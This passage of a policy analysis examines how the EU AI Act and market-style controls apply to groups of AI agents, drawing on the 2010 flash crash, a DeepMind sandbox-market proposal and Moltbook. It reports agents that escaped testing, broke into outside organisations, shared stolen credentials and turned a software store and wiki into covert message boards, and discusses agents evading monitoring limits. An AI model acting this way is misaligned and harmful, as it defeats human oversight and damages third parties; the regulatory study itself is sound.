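Common control is not enough to trigger this rule. A firm might use an orchestrator to send 1,000 agents to probe outside computers for security holes. The firm would control all of the agents and would have given them a joint task, but that task is not on the high-risk list. The group may well fit the general definition of an AI system, but that classification would bring few duties.

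In the second set-up, a bank buys an agent that summarises documents from one company and an agent that forecasts income from another, and connects them to decide personal loan applications. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The bank is therefore the provider of the loan system.

BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that the draft would make the two suppliers responsible as well, because of a decision only the bank made. The draft passage on combinations explains how to classify the combined system but not who is responsible for it. The more natural reading is that the bank is, and the Commission should say so in the separate guidelines it is preparing on Article 25.

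BSA also objects to how the draft treats general-purpose systems. If a supplier presents its agent as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would presume that the agent is meant for those uses too. The summarising agent could then be high-risk before the bank bought it. BSA complains that no supplier can technically prevent every such use, but the draft asks suppliers to state clear and consistent limits to customers, which is much easier. A supplier that prohibits use in lending in its terms while advertising to banks would rightly fail that requirement.

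When agents meet by chance, the rule on combinations does not apply. An insurer's claims agent and a garage chain's booking agent that keep cancelling each other's work have no joint purpose, because nobody intended them to work together. Nugteren points out that the draft does not cover such risks between agents under separate control. The two agents probably aren't high-risk on their own either, since the high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not car repairs.

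Even if both agents were high-risk, the Act would treat them as separate systems. Article 72(2) requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems after release, where relevant. Each provider would analyse its own agent's part in the loop, and neither would have to share its findings with the other.

### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission thinks the Act already covers agents. Its help desk answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, describes the existing definitions of a system and a model as "sufficient to cover AI agents". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, took the same position in June 2026, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

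That settles whether an agent is an AI system, but not how many systems a group of agents makes. The help desk notes that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents, but doesn't say whether such a configuration is one system or several. It calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary" and says that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has sought outside help with testing agents.

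Some of the Act's rules apply to agents whether or not they are high-risk, including bans on harmful manipulation and a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. Nugteren finds a gap in this duty too. A customer may learn that the assistant is an AI without learning that five agents from three companies shaped its answer.

### The training-compute threshold

The Act classifies models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, and it can generate language, images or video. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A provider can try to rebut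 the presumption.

The count includes the computing used for pre-training, fine-tuning before release and generating synthetic training data. It excludes inference, the computing used to run the finished model.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP, the cutoff is $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

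This test has the same weakness as a limit on each agent. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the total more than doubles ($1.3^3 \approx 2.2$), though each adds less than a third. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still look at how much the model's abilities had changed.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its size, training data, benchmark performance, autonomy and access to tools. The Commission can also consider the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This is the closest the Act comes to the bank regulators' test of size and connection. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to risks. One of its members is Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the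 attack on Hugging Face.

Autonomy and tool use could justify designating a small model that works unusually well in groups. But each designation applies to a single model, even if the danger comes from two models working together.

The threshold itself is out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to an update. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note had prioritised reviewing the threshold in 2026 and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. This is the wrong order for groups of agents, because a higher threshold would still apply to one model at a time, whereas new criteria could take account of how a model behaves among other agents.

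US states have set the threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million, but it does not combine the computing power used to train separate models.

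### Adding up models and agents

Suppose a developer trains three models with $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP each. One plans, one writes code and one checks the results, and customers use them as a team. Together they took

$$3 \times (4\times10^{24}) = 1.2\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

to train. The total is 20% above the threshold, but each model is at 40% of it, so the Act presumes no systemic risk.

The total is a poor guide to what the team can do, even though this looks like an obvious case for an aggregation rule. Three models trained on similar data will have learned many of the same things, so the team may be much less capable than one model trained with $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. Adding the figures can also count the same compute more than once. If the developer used $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train a shared base model and $10^{24}$ to turn it into each of the three specialists, the figure for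 each specialist is $4\times10^{24}$, but the developer used only $6\times10^{24}$ in all.

Testing the three models as a team would be better. Nobody could have learned from total training compute how much more dangerous Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B were together than alone.

Next, suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as used the OpenAI agents' message board, run on a model with $10^{11}$ active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses for each token. A token is a word or part of a word. If each agent processes $10^8$ tokens, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter, the inference compute is

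$$1{,}200 \times 10^8 \times 2 \times 10^{11} = 2.4\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is 0.24% of the threshold. The estimate excludes the extra computation needed to process long documents, but even ten times as much would be only 2.4%. A firm would need about 500,000 of these agents to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP.

By comparison, a chatbot on the same model might have 100 million daily users, who mostly want help with homework and recipes. If each person uses 5,000 tokens a day, the chatbot needs $10^{23}$ FLOP a day and reaches a total of $10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days.

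| What the regulator counts | FLOP | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training one of the three models | $4\times10^{24}$ | 40% |
| Training all three | $1.2\times10^{25}$ | 120% |
| Running the 1,200 agents | $2.4\times10^{22}$ | 0.24% |
| Running the chatbot for 100 days | $10^{25}$ | 100% |

Adding inference to the existing count would therefore include the recipes but miss a coordinated attack. It would also penalise inefficiency, since a model that needs ten times as many tokens to answer the same question would seem ten times as dangerous.

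The training threshold measures only the compute used to train a model, so it doesn't reflect how many copies the developer runs, what the agents have permission to do, whether they can reach each other, or how much their results improve when they work longer on a problem. It is still an easy way to find developers whose models deserve close attention. OpenAI's latest models are almost certainly above it, so the Act's duties on models can apply to OpenAI without anyone counting its agents.

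Some of those duties already concern groups of agents. According to Nugteren, the code of practice that accompanies the Act lists collusion and miscoordination as tendencies that providers of the most advanced models should test for, though the tests still cover one model at a time.

### Reporting an incident with more than one cause

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads "directly or indirectly" to serious harm, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property.

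The Commission published draft guidance on this duty in 2025. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz criticised it in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (January 2026) for assuming that one system causes each incident and that the harm comes from one event. In one of their examples, prices rose at German petrol stations that used pricing algorithms, although no program had failed. They also cite a 2025 cyberattack in which state-linked hackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude, none of which would clearly have been reportable on its own.

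The criticism applies more to the guidance than to the Act. The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad enough to cover a system that was only one of several causes, and an "incident" does not have to be a malfunction. If two high-risk systems jointly caused a blackout, both providers might have to report it, but nobody would have to combine the two reports.

The two examples also need different remedies. Anthropic could connect the hackers' tasks because it had all the logs, so a rule about cumulative harm would be enough. No company had all the logs in the petrol station case, and pricing fuel is not on the high-risk list, so better guidance on Article 73 would not have produced a report. Competition authorities are better placed to handle it.

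Latham & Watkins expected final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. Nugteren was still describing it as a draft after May 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The delay matters less because the article that defines which systems are high-risk is also postponed until December 2027, so the reporting duty probably has almost nothing to apply to before then.

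Regulators could still add a question to the reporting form about which other AI systems the provider's system was exchanging data or actions with when the harm occurred. Authorities could use the answers to match reports about the same event. Nugteren also recommends joint investigations across providers and a way for researchers and users to report incidents. Outsiders can sometimes see a pattern that would not appear in any provider's logs, as the discovery of OpenAI agents' messages on a German wiki illustrates.

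Article 55 separately requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Article 55 duty suits an incident like the attack on Hugging Face better than Article 73 does, because one developer can give a single account of everything its models did, however many agents took part. It works less well if the agents run on several developers' models.

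### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these rules involves agents that escaped during testing. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI, over the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic, over a model that broke into three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Without naming the companies, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

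Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wants to know whether the agents breached any organisations based in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover, but says only that it is assessing the replies.

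The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing or development of a model before the provider puts it on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption is a serious problem for the Commission. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. The Commission has a better argument in the Act's preamble, under which providers are expected to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. That argument works for a model that eventually goes on sale, but it is much weaker for one that the developer keeps for itself, even though such a model may be more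 dangerous.

The exemption also applies model by model. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's experimental model, but about 5% ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, the Act could cover about 35 of the 700 attackers and exempt the rest, even though they were working together. An investigator who looked only at the 35 could not explain what those agents did, because they shared notes and credentials with the others.

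The EU could fix this by ending the exemption for any test in which agents access outside computers without permission, and by letting the AI Office examine every agent connected to the breach. It would not have to decide whether the 700 agents were one system for every purpose. Laboratories could still run risky tests as long as the tests stayed contained.

### Do the definitions need changing?

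Nannini and colleagues make the best case for keeping the Act's definitions unchanged. The Act does not define agents because its drafters chose to regulate what systems do, whatever their design. Agents plan, use tools and change things outside themselves, and the existing definition of a system covers all of this. A special category would also give companies a reason to argue that their products fall just outside it.

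They do conclude, however, that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They also want providers to begin with a complete inventory of what an agent can do, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. This would help a regulator decide which agents to test together. OpenAI's inventory would have included the shared software store, but not the agents' later use of it as a message board.

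*Regulating AI Agents* takes the opposite view, arguing that the Act assumes a system has a clear boundary when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has a definite role. Anthropic's experiments with an AI-run vending machine give reason to doubt that risks stay stable. Adding another agent as "CEO" improved results considerably in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

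The Act covers individual agents, as its defenders argue, but its critics are right that it does not specify where a group of agents begins or ends. A legal definition of "agent" would not fill that gap, because two agents that both met it could still be one system or two. Nugteren suggests that the Commission consider classifying agents above a certain level of autonomy as high-risk, whatever their purpose. That could bring the insurer's claims agent under the Act, but the garage's agent would remain a separate system.

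Guidance from the Commission would be a smaller change and would do more for joint testing. Article 9 already requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse reasonably foreseeable risks, and meeting other companies' agents is becoming foreseeable for any agent that works online. Nobody can test an agent against every possible partner, but Nugteren proposes testing how it behaves under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions, and alongside systems that have different goals. The Commission could ask for these tests before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, without changing either definition.

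## Regulating the place where agents meet: the 2010 flash crash and Google DeepMind's proposal

Even careful testing will miss some harmful interactions between agents, but regulators can prepare for them by controlling the place where agents interact. US financial regulators did this after 6 May 2010, when trading programs with different owners helped send the stock market sharply down and back up within about half an hour. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed similar controls for AI agents.

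### Half an hour in May

The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already unsteady, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

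That rule works badly when trading is heavy but there are few buyers. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, bought some of the contracts and soon tried to sell them again, largely to each other. According to the joint report, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Those trades alone would have led the fund's program to sell about 2,400 more contracts (9% of 27,000), although the firms had absorbed almost none of the earlier ones.

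By 2:45:28, orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), the only place where the E-mini trades, then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange reopened with an auction, as it does every morning, and prices steadied and began to recover.

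Shares fell as well, because some traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Accenture's share price fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Exchanges cancelled only these trades, so someone who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price had to bear the loss.

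### Normal programs in an abnormal market

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted over 15,000 trading accounts by how they traded, using the three days before the crash to identify 16 high-frequency accounts. They found that the relationship between these accounts' buying and price movements did not change during the crash. The 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total during those three days or the day of the crash. Together with slower intermediaries, they held at most 6,000, or 8% of what the fund wanted to sell.

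The analysis pools the 16 accounts, so it cannot show that every program behaved as usual. But it suggests that an inspector testing one of the programs on 5 May would have found nothing wrong with it. The crash came from the interaction between a large sale and many programs that each avoided holding large positions for long.

### Who caused it?

Within a day of the joint report's release, CME objected that the fund made less than 5% of the sales in the last three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. The joint report's figures fit the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45.

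In 2015 the US government also blamed the crash on Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. The CFTC found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and received a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

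*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) concludes that Sarao is highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They examined E-mini orders to the millisecond and found that imbalances between buy and sell orders at prices far from the market, where his orders were, had little or no effect on later prices. The joint report's explanation fits their data better. A third study, by Menkveld and Yueshen and also titled *The Flash Crash*, puts more weight on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices aligned between markets.

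The pause might not have caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. This happened so soon after the CME pause that it is impossible to tell from the timing whether the pause or the labelling caused the recovery. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the pause, but that the number of orders near the market price stayed much lower than before.

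Still, the exchange could pause trading without knowing whether the fund, Sarao or the high-frequency firms were at fault. That is a large advantage over any rule that requires a regulator to first identify the program that caused the crash, since experts with full order records were still arguing about the cause six years later.

### Four changes to the market

US regulators responded to the 2010 flash crash by changing the rules of the market. They did not declare the trading programs a single system or designate the largest trading firms as systemically important.

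Price bands now limit how far each share can trade from its average price over the last five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5% above or below that average. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Under these limits, with Accenture's average at $39.98, nobody could have sold its shares for less than about $37.98. The bands move with the average, so they slow a long fall without preventing it. They also set off nearly 1,300 pauses on 24 August 2015, many in funds that hold baskets of shares, and each pause made it harder for traders to work out what related funds were worth.

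Market-wide halts stop all US stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The older rule required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, so it did not apply on 6 May 2010. The new rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On two of those days the market fell further after trading resumed, closing down about 9.5% and 12%. A halt gives people time to think, but it cannot do much to limit a fall caused by real bad news.

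Brokers also have to check customers' orders before they reach an exchange, and block any that exceed credit limits or look like mistakes. Some brokers had previously let customers trade directly under the broker's name without such checks. The rule was already in force in August 2012, when a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The rule had not stopped the program, but it made Knight clearly responsible, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls.

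The last change was the creation of a common record. The joint report took almost five months, partly because investigators had to assemble data from many places. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which follows each order from its arrival to its execution or cancellation. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms, describes it as the market-wide record for shares and listed options, and notes that it has replaced older records. But it does not cover futures, so an investigator studying the same crash today would still have to get the E-mini orders from another source.

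The record's future is also uncertain. In April 2026 the SEC asked for comments on the record's costs, purpose and privacy (Deloitte, *SEC Requests Feedback on Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). The law firm Katten notes that one question was whether the SEC needs the record at all. By August the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, planned to rescind the 2012 rule and restructure the system (Roland, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, 2026). Firms no longer have to report customers' personal information to it (Atkins, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). A shared log for AI agents would probably face the same arguments about who pays for it and who can see it.

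### A general intelligence made of narrower agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) proposes applying market controls to AI agents. It addresses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can perform any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release. The paper argues that AGI may instead first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that can do together what none can do alone.

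Agents might do this on a small scale to produce a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the revenue figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trend. An orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

The argument is mainly economic. The best general model costs too much for most jobs, so companies will use cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. Shared standards such as Agent2Agent let agents from different companies find and hire each other. The group's general ability could then build up slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone adds a better orchestrator. The group could hire people for the jobs it can't do, as long as the agents still set the goals.

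Part of this case has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. METR reported in November 2026 that public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. A single model may therefore reach general ability before a patchwork of specialist agents does. But the danger from groups of agents doesn't depend on which comes first, or on the agents being specialists. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, and they benefited from their numbers and from sharing notes.

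### How the controlled market would work

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents hire and trade with each other in "sandbox" markets, where an operator monitors every connection to the outside world. Suppose the 40 freight companies' booking agents had to use such a market. Each agent, and any agent it created, would have a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. If one company's agent started 500 helpers, the operator could see at once that they all belonged to that company.

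Each agent would also register a role, which would determine the tools and data it could use. It would build a reputation and might have to deposit money before taking on risky work. It would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had behaved maliciously or negligently. A log that nobody could alter would record what every agent did.

The market would limit agents that created new agents too quickly, took too much computing power or suddenly became much better at test tasks. The operator could quarantine them or ration their resources. Circuit breakers would start with milder steps, such as higher fees or lower request limits for the fastest agents, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. The agents could resume only after someone had worked out what had gone wrong.

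A small fee on every interaction would discourage spam, but a fee that legitimate businesses can afford will not deter a small group with a serious purpose. At one cent per message, a freight agent that sends 300 messages a day would pay $3 a day, while an agent that sends ten million would pay $100,000. The 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged would have cost only $700.

The identity rule looks like the most useful part of the proposal because it would show when several agents are under common control. But the registered owner might be a shell company, so a regulator would still need something like the futures rule's tests of who chooses the trades.

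### Recognising a group that has become too capable

A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork of agents has no release date, so Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that routinely solve many kinds of tasks that no member can solve alone. The operator would track the hardest tasks that the best teams complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. It would also map which agents talk to each other and look for a stable, closely connected "intelligence core", especially one that is acquiring resources.

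Comparing a team with its individual members requires separating the effect of working together from that of extra computing power. Suppose the best single agent solves 200 of 500 test tasks, or 300 if given the whole team's computing power, and a team of 20 solves 330. Working together then accounts for only 30 of the 130 additional tasks, and the extra computing power accounts for the other 100. A regulator may still care about all 330, but needs to know whether breaking up the team would make any difference.

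The map of connections would produce false alarms too. A payroll department's agents might exchange a lot of data with the same few partners every day without threatening anyone. The operator could use the map to choose which groups to test, but a group's connections would be a poor reason to shut it down.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect capable agents to evade fixed limits by staying just below them, so they want the triggers to change and remain secret. Published limits can cause problems even among people. In January 2016, China's new trading halts closed its stock markets early on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators quickly suspended the halts. Secret triggers avoid such a rush, but a company must also be able to challenge a halt, so the operator should have to explain each one afterwards to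 the company and the regulator.

### Agents can meet somewhere else

The CME could stop every E-mini trade because they all took place on its exchange. But shares trade in many places, and more than three minutes after E-mini trading resumed, Accenture fell to one cent. According to INSEAD Knowledge's account of Menkveld and Yueshen's study, share prices had stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and the shares that first showed this mismatch were the first to crash. Halting agents on one platform could likewise fail to prevent problems in their connected activities elsewhere.

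AI agents have far more places to meet than traders do, because they can use any file, website or database where one agent can write and another can read. OpenAI's agents turned a software store and a German wiki into message boards. Tomašev and colleagues call the difficulty of containing agents the "leakage problem": a market is valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so is a possible way out of the market. A network that anyone's agent can join is even harder to seal off.

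Companies may leave as well. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more. That might work for a bank choosing an agent to handle its accounts, but it might work less well for a shopper who wants the cheapest flight.

Traders stay on exchanges because they find buyers there and because the law requires most futures trading to take place there. A controlled market for agents also needs to give them reasons to stay. Freight agents will use the market if they can book and pay for shipments only there, but they can exchange messages almost anywhere. Regulators should therefore put the strictest controls on services that agents can't easily replace, such as payments, cloud computing and access to hospital systems.

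That would give the operators of those services a lot of power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the market's central controls. Google, which owns DeepMind, developed Agent2Agent and sells AI agents. It therefore should not be the sole operator of a market that its rivals have to use. An independent operator would at least have no agents of its own to favour.

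### The cost of stopping everyone

A five-second pause does most traders very little harm. The joint advisory committee that reviewed the crash thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Pauses for AI agents would have to be much longer, because a single step can take an agent minutes and the OpenAI agents worked together for days.

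A long pause can itself do harm. It may catch a freight agent that has cancelled one truck and not yet booked another. An ambulance service can't wait for a market operator to classify an anomaly. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity and require safe ways to restart, but every company will say its own agents are essential. The regulator should therefore settle the exemptions in advance and make the exempt services practise working without the market.

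Having people approve every important action instead would be slow and expensive. If 1,200 agents each made five requests an hour, and each request took 30 seconds to check, the operator would need 50 people working without a break. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a capable group of agents might overwhelm or manipulate its human checkers. They say that many of their measures still need development, and recommend starting with narrow, controllable uses.

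### When rules for the venue are enough

Rules for the venue can replace some of the legal effects of treating a group as one system, but not all of them.

| Legal effect | Can rules for the venue replace it? |
|---|---|
| Counting agents together | No, but verified owners make the count much easier |
| Testing the group | No, though the venue's records can show which agents to test together |
| Making one party answerable | No, because a pause doesn't compensate anyone |
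| Requiring one incident report | Yes, for everything that happened on the venue |
| Stopping the whole group | Yes, if the agents can't continue elsewhere |

Venue rules alone work best when the harm comes from the interaction, the agents have different owners and no common plan, and breaking the connection ends the problem. The flash crash met these conditions, as does the cancellation loop between the insurer's agent and the garage chain's agent. If both agents use the same booking platform, the platform can limit repeated cancellations without anyone having to decide whether they form a group.

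When a company splits its work among many agents to avoid a limit, venue rules can help enforce a rule that counts the agents together, but they can't replace it. They also don't settle who should pay for harm that a group of agents has already done. Tomašev and colleagues propose market controls alongside single-system treatment, and they point to company law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity, as a model for groups of agents.

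A rule for the venue alone might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI had acted early enough. Making the software store read-only on 7 July, before the agents had found each other, would have removed the channel they later used, though the wiki suggests they might have looked for another. By 11 July they held stolen credentials and controlled an outside computer, so closing the store would no longer have stopped them.

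## Agents with many owners: Moltbook and the three tiers of governance

OpenAI could have ended the attack on Hugging Face at any point by shutting down its own agents. Nobody has that power over a group of agents owned by thousands of different people. The largest public example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026.

### Who was on Moltbook?

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit, except that agents write the posts and vote on them, while people are only supposed to watch. To join, a person set up an agent, usually with OpenClaw, and claimed it publicly on X. The agent then woke every few hours, read the site and decided whether to write anything.

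More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook in its first three days, and the site soon reported 1.5 million. Some seemed to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and others published manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

The security firm Wiz examined the site's database and reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit registrations, so one person with a short program could have created a million agents. It also had no way to check whether an AI or a human had written a post. Anyone who found the database could take over any agent or rewrite any post. Moltbook fixed these faults about three hours after Wiz first contacted its maintainer.

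Most of the registered agents did not post or comment, so a regulator that measured the group by registrations would have overestimated how many were active. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 that posted or commented at least once in the first eight months. Around 124,000 were active in the busiest week, soon after the launch, and the weekly figure later fell by more than 90%.

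### What the agents did together

It is also unclear how much of the activity was the agents' own. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post will do so at odd times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

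An agent whose posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. An agent with gaps of 12, 18 and 30 minutes and then 15 hours also posts every four hours on average, but its CoV is about 1.6. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% were classed as autonomous and 55% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

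These labels are rough. An agent on an unreliable laptop would look human-influenced, and one whose owner had told it to advertise a cryptocurrency every four hours would look autonomous. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. About 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. Li explains that the regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. But Li also found an unusually high share of regular agents over the first few days and says this is because they did not need reconnecting, which contradicts the first explanation.

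The origins of the famous posts are somewhat clearer. Li traced six widespread themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts about Crustafarianism and AI consciousness came from accounts with irregular timing, and agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions. The timing data could not classify the originators of two of the six themes, so the findings do not prove that people wrote the posts, but they are a good reason to doubt that the agents invented a religion by themselves.

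Some apparent coordination may have been one person running several accounts. On 5 February, four accounts posted about 118,000 comments. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes at one point that a single person ran all four, but accepts that several people could have run them, because the accounts' comments were more varied than a typical agent's. If one person did run them, the episode is a case of common control.

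On the same day, an agent started a thread called "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels", in which it proposed that agents vote for each other's posts and use the reputation they gained to launch a cryptocurrency token. The thread drew hundreds of comments within days. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) thinks the thread best fits the category of AI systems that learn to collude without human direction. That goes too far, because nobody has shown that any agent joined the cartel, or that the agent who proposed it came up with the idea without its owner.

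Addleshaw Goddard points out that European competition authorities can treat a company as part of a cartel if it receives rivals' sensitive information and does not publicly distance itself. If courts extended that rule to agents, a company that owns an agent could be held liable because the agent read a proposal and did not respond, even if no employee saw it.

The agents did influence each other modestly. *MoltNet* (2026), which tracked 148,000 of them for a month, found that they responded to social rewards, picked up the norms of particular communities and enforced them. But they rarely held conversations. In Li's data, only about 1% of the links between agents ran both ways, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. De Marzo and colleagues found that attention on Moltbook rises and fades much as it does among people online. This similarity is weak evidence that the agents form a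 collective agent, since the users of a site like Reddit don't form one.

None of this supports treating Moltbook as a single system. For counting agents against a limit, it would make more sense to group them by owner, which gives 17,000 groups. The operator could stop all posting, as the February shutdown showed, but owners could still use their agents for other work.

### Meta takes over

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price and hired its two founders, as Fortune (2026) reported. Within days the site had new terms of service, quoted by Gizmodo, that made users "solely responsible" for their agents' "actions or omissions". The terms may protect Meta in a dispute with a user, but a contract between the two cannot stop an outsider from suing Meta.

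Meta also seems to have wanted Moltbook's records of who owns each agent. TechRound quotes an internal post in which the Meta executive Vishal Shah described a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". The registry was probably far from complete, because in June Moltbook listed about 2.9 million registered agents but only about 207,000 (7%) as human-verified.

### Three tiers of governance

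*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, offers a way to sort such cases by how much governance all the agents share, regardless of how many there are or what they do.

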